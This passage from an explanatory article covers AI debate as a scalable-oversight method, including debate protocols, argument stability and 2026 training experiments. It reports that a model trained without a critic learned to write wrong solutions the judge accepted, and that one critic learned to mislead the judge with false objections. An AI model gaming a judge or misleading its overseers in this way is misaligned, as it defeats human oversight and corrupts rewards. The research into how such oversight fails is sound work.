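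If Alice is honest and Bob gives a true subclaim a very low probability, Alice can pursue that subclaim. Eventually Bob must either contradict an earlier estimate or face the judge, who checks the last claim directly. The rewards grow with each round, so Bob loses more when caught than Bob could have gained in earlier rounds.

An honest Alice can still lose if an argument is fragile. Suppose a claim depends on 50 facts, all of them true. Bob says that exactly one is false, which would make the claim false, but that it could equally well be any of them. He therefore gives each fact a 98 percent chance of being true. Alice can't win much by attacking any one of these estimates, because each is off by only 2 percentage points.

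The protocol therefore requires *stability*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion.

| Argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do | 10 of the 40 | 4 |
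| Most of 99 papers support a claim, and 50 of them do | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All 50 facts must be true | 1 of the 50 | 50 |

In the first row, flipping a random quarter of the 40 supporting studies always removes the majority. Each study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

If Alice has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects even the correct ones, so a lack of stability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The protocol also works only when each claim has few subclaims. The computation Bob may need grows roughly with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 revision corrected it.

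Programs are often fragile in this sense. One wrong unit caused the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, however good the rest of the software was. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests adding redundancy, for example by having Alice supply enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one. Debaters could also use a proof checker for exact claims and save debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

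### A limit on clever rules

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, simpler protocol based on the same idea. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

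With the 60 studies, Bob picks one of the 40 that supposedly support the drug. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least ten of those 40 subclaims must be false, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one. Over five levels with the same structure, the chance that Bob picks a false claim at every level is at least 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times would catch a false argument with 99 percent probability. The full tree has almost 778 million claims at the bottom.

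Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question. Prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only as a source of answers and relies on no further structure in them. Better rules alone therefore can't make fragile arguments easy to check.

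The theory also assumes that correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct answer to the original claim, and that people can easily verify this. The museum tree fails this condition because it leaves out the wheelchair. A debater who knew about the wheelchair could object to the split, but if neither debater knew, the judge could follow every rule and still approve the wrong budget.

### Training with an opponent

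Researchers have recently begun to test whether debate works as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic and argued that the solution was wrong.

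Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when a program checked the answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. On questions without a known answer, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, so they couldn't stop training at that point. A still weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the model reply to the critic compensated for this.

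Other experiments in 2026 had less encouraging results. Kenton and colleagues describe one by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. In another, by Elasky and colleagues, debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The judges' abilities may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI models, on scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Debate helped the people but not the weaker models, so results from AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help a human overseer.

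In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge saw the whole solution, so the experiment showed the value of an opponent but didn't test whether debaters can divide a problem well. The critics also needed a word limit. Without one, their criticisms grew longer and they won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left them too little room to explain a real mistake.
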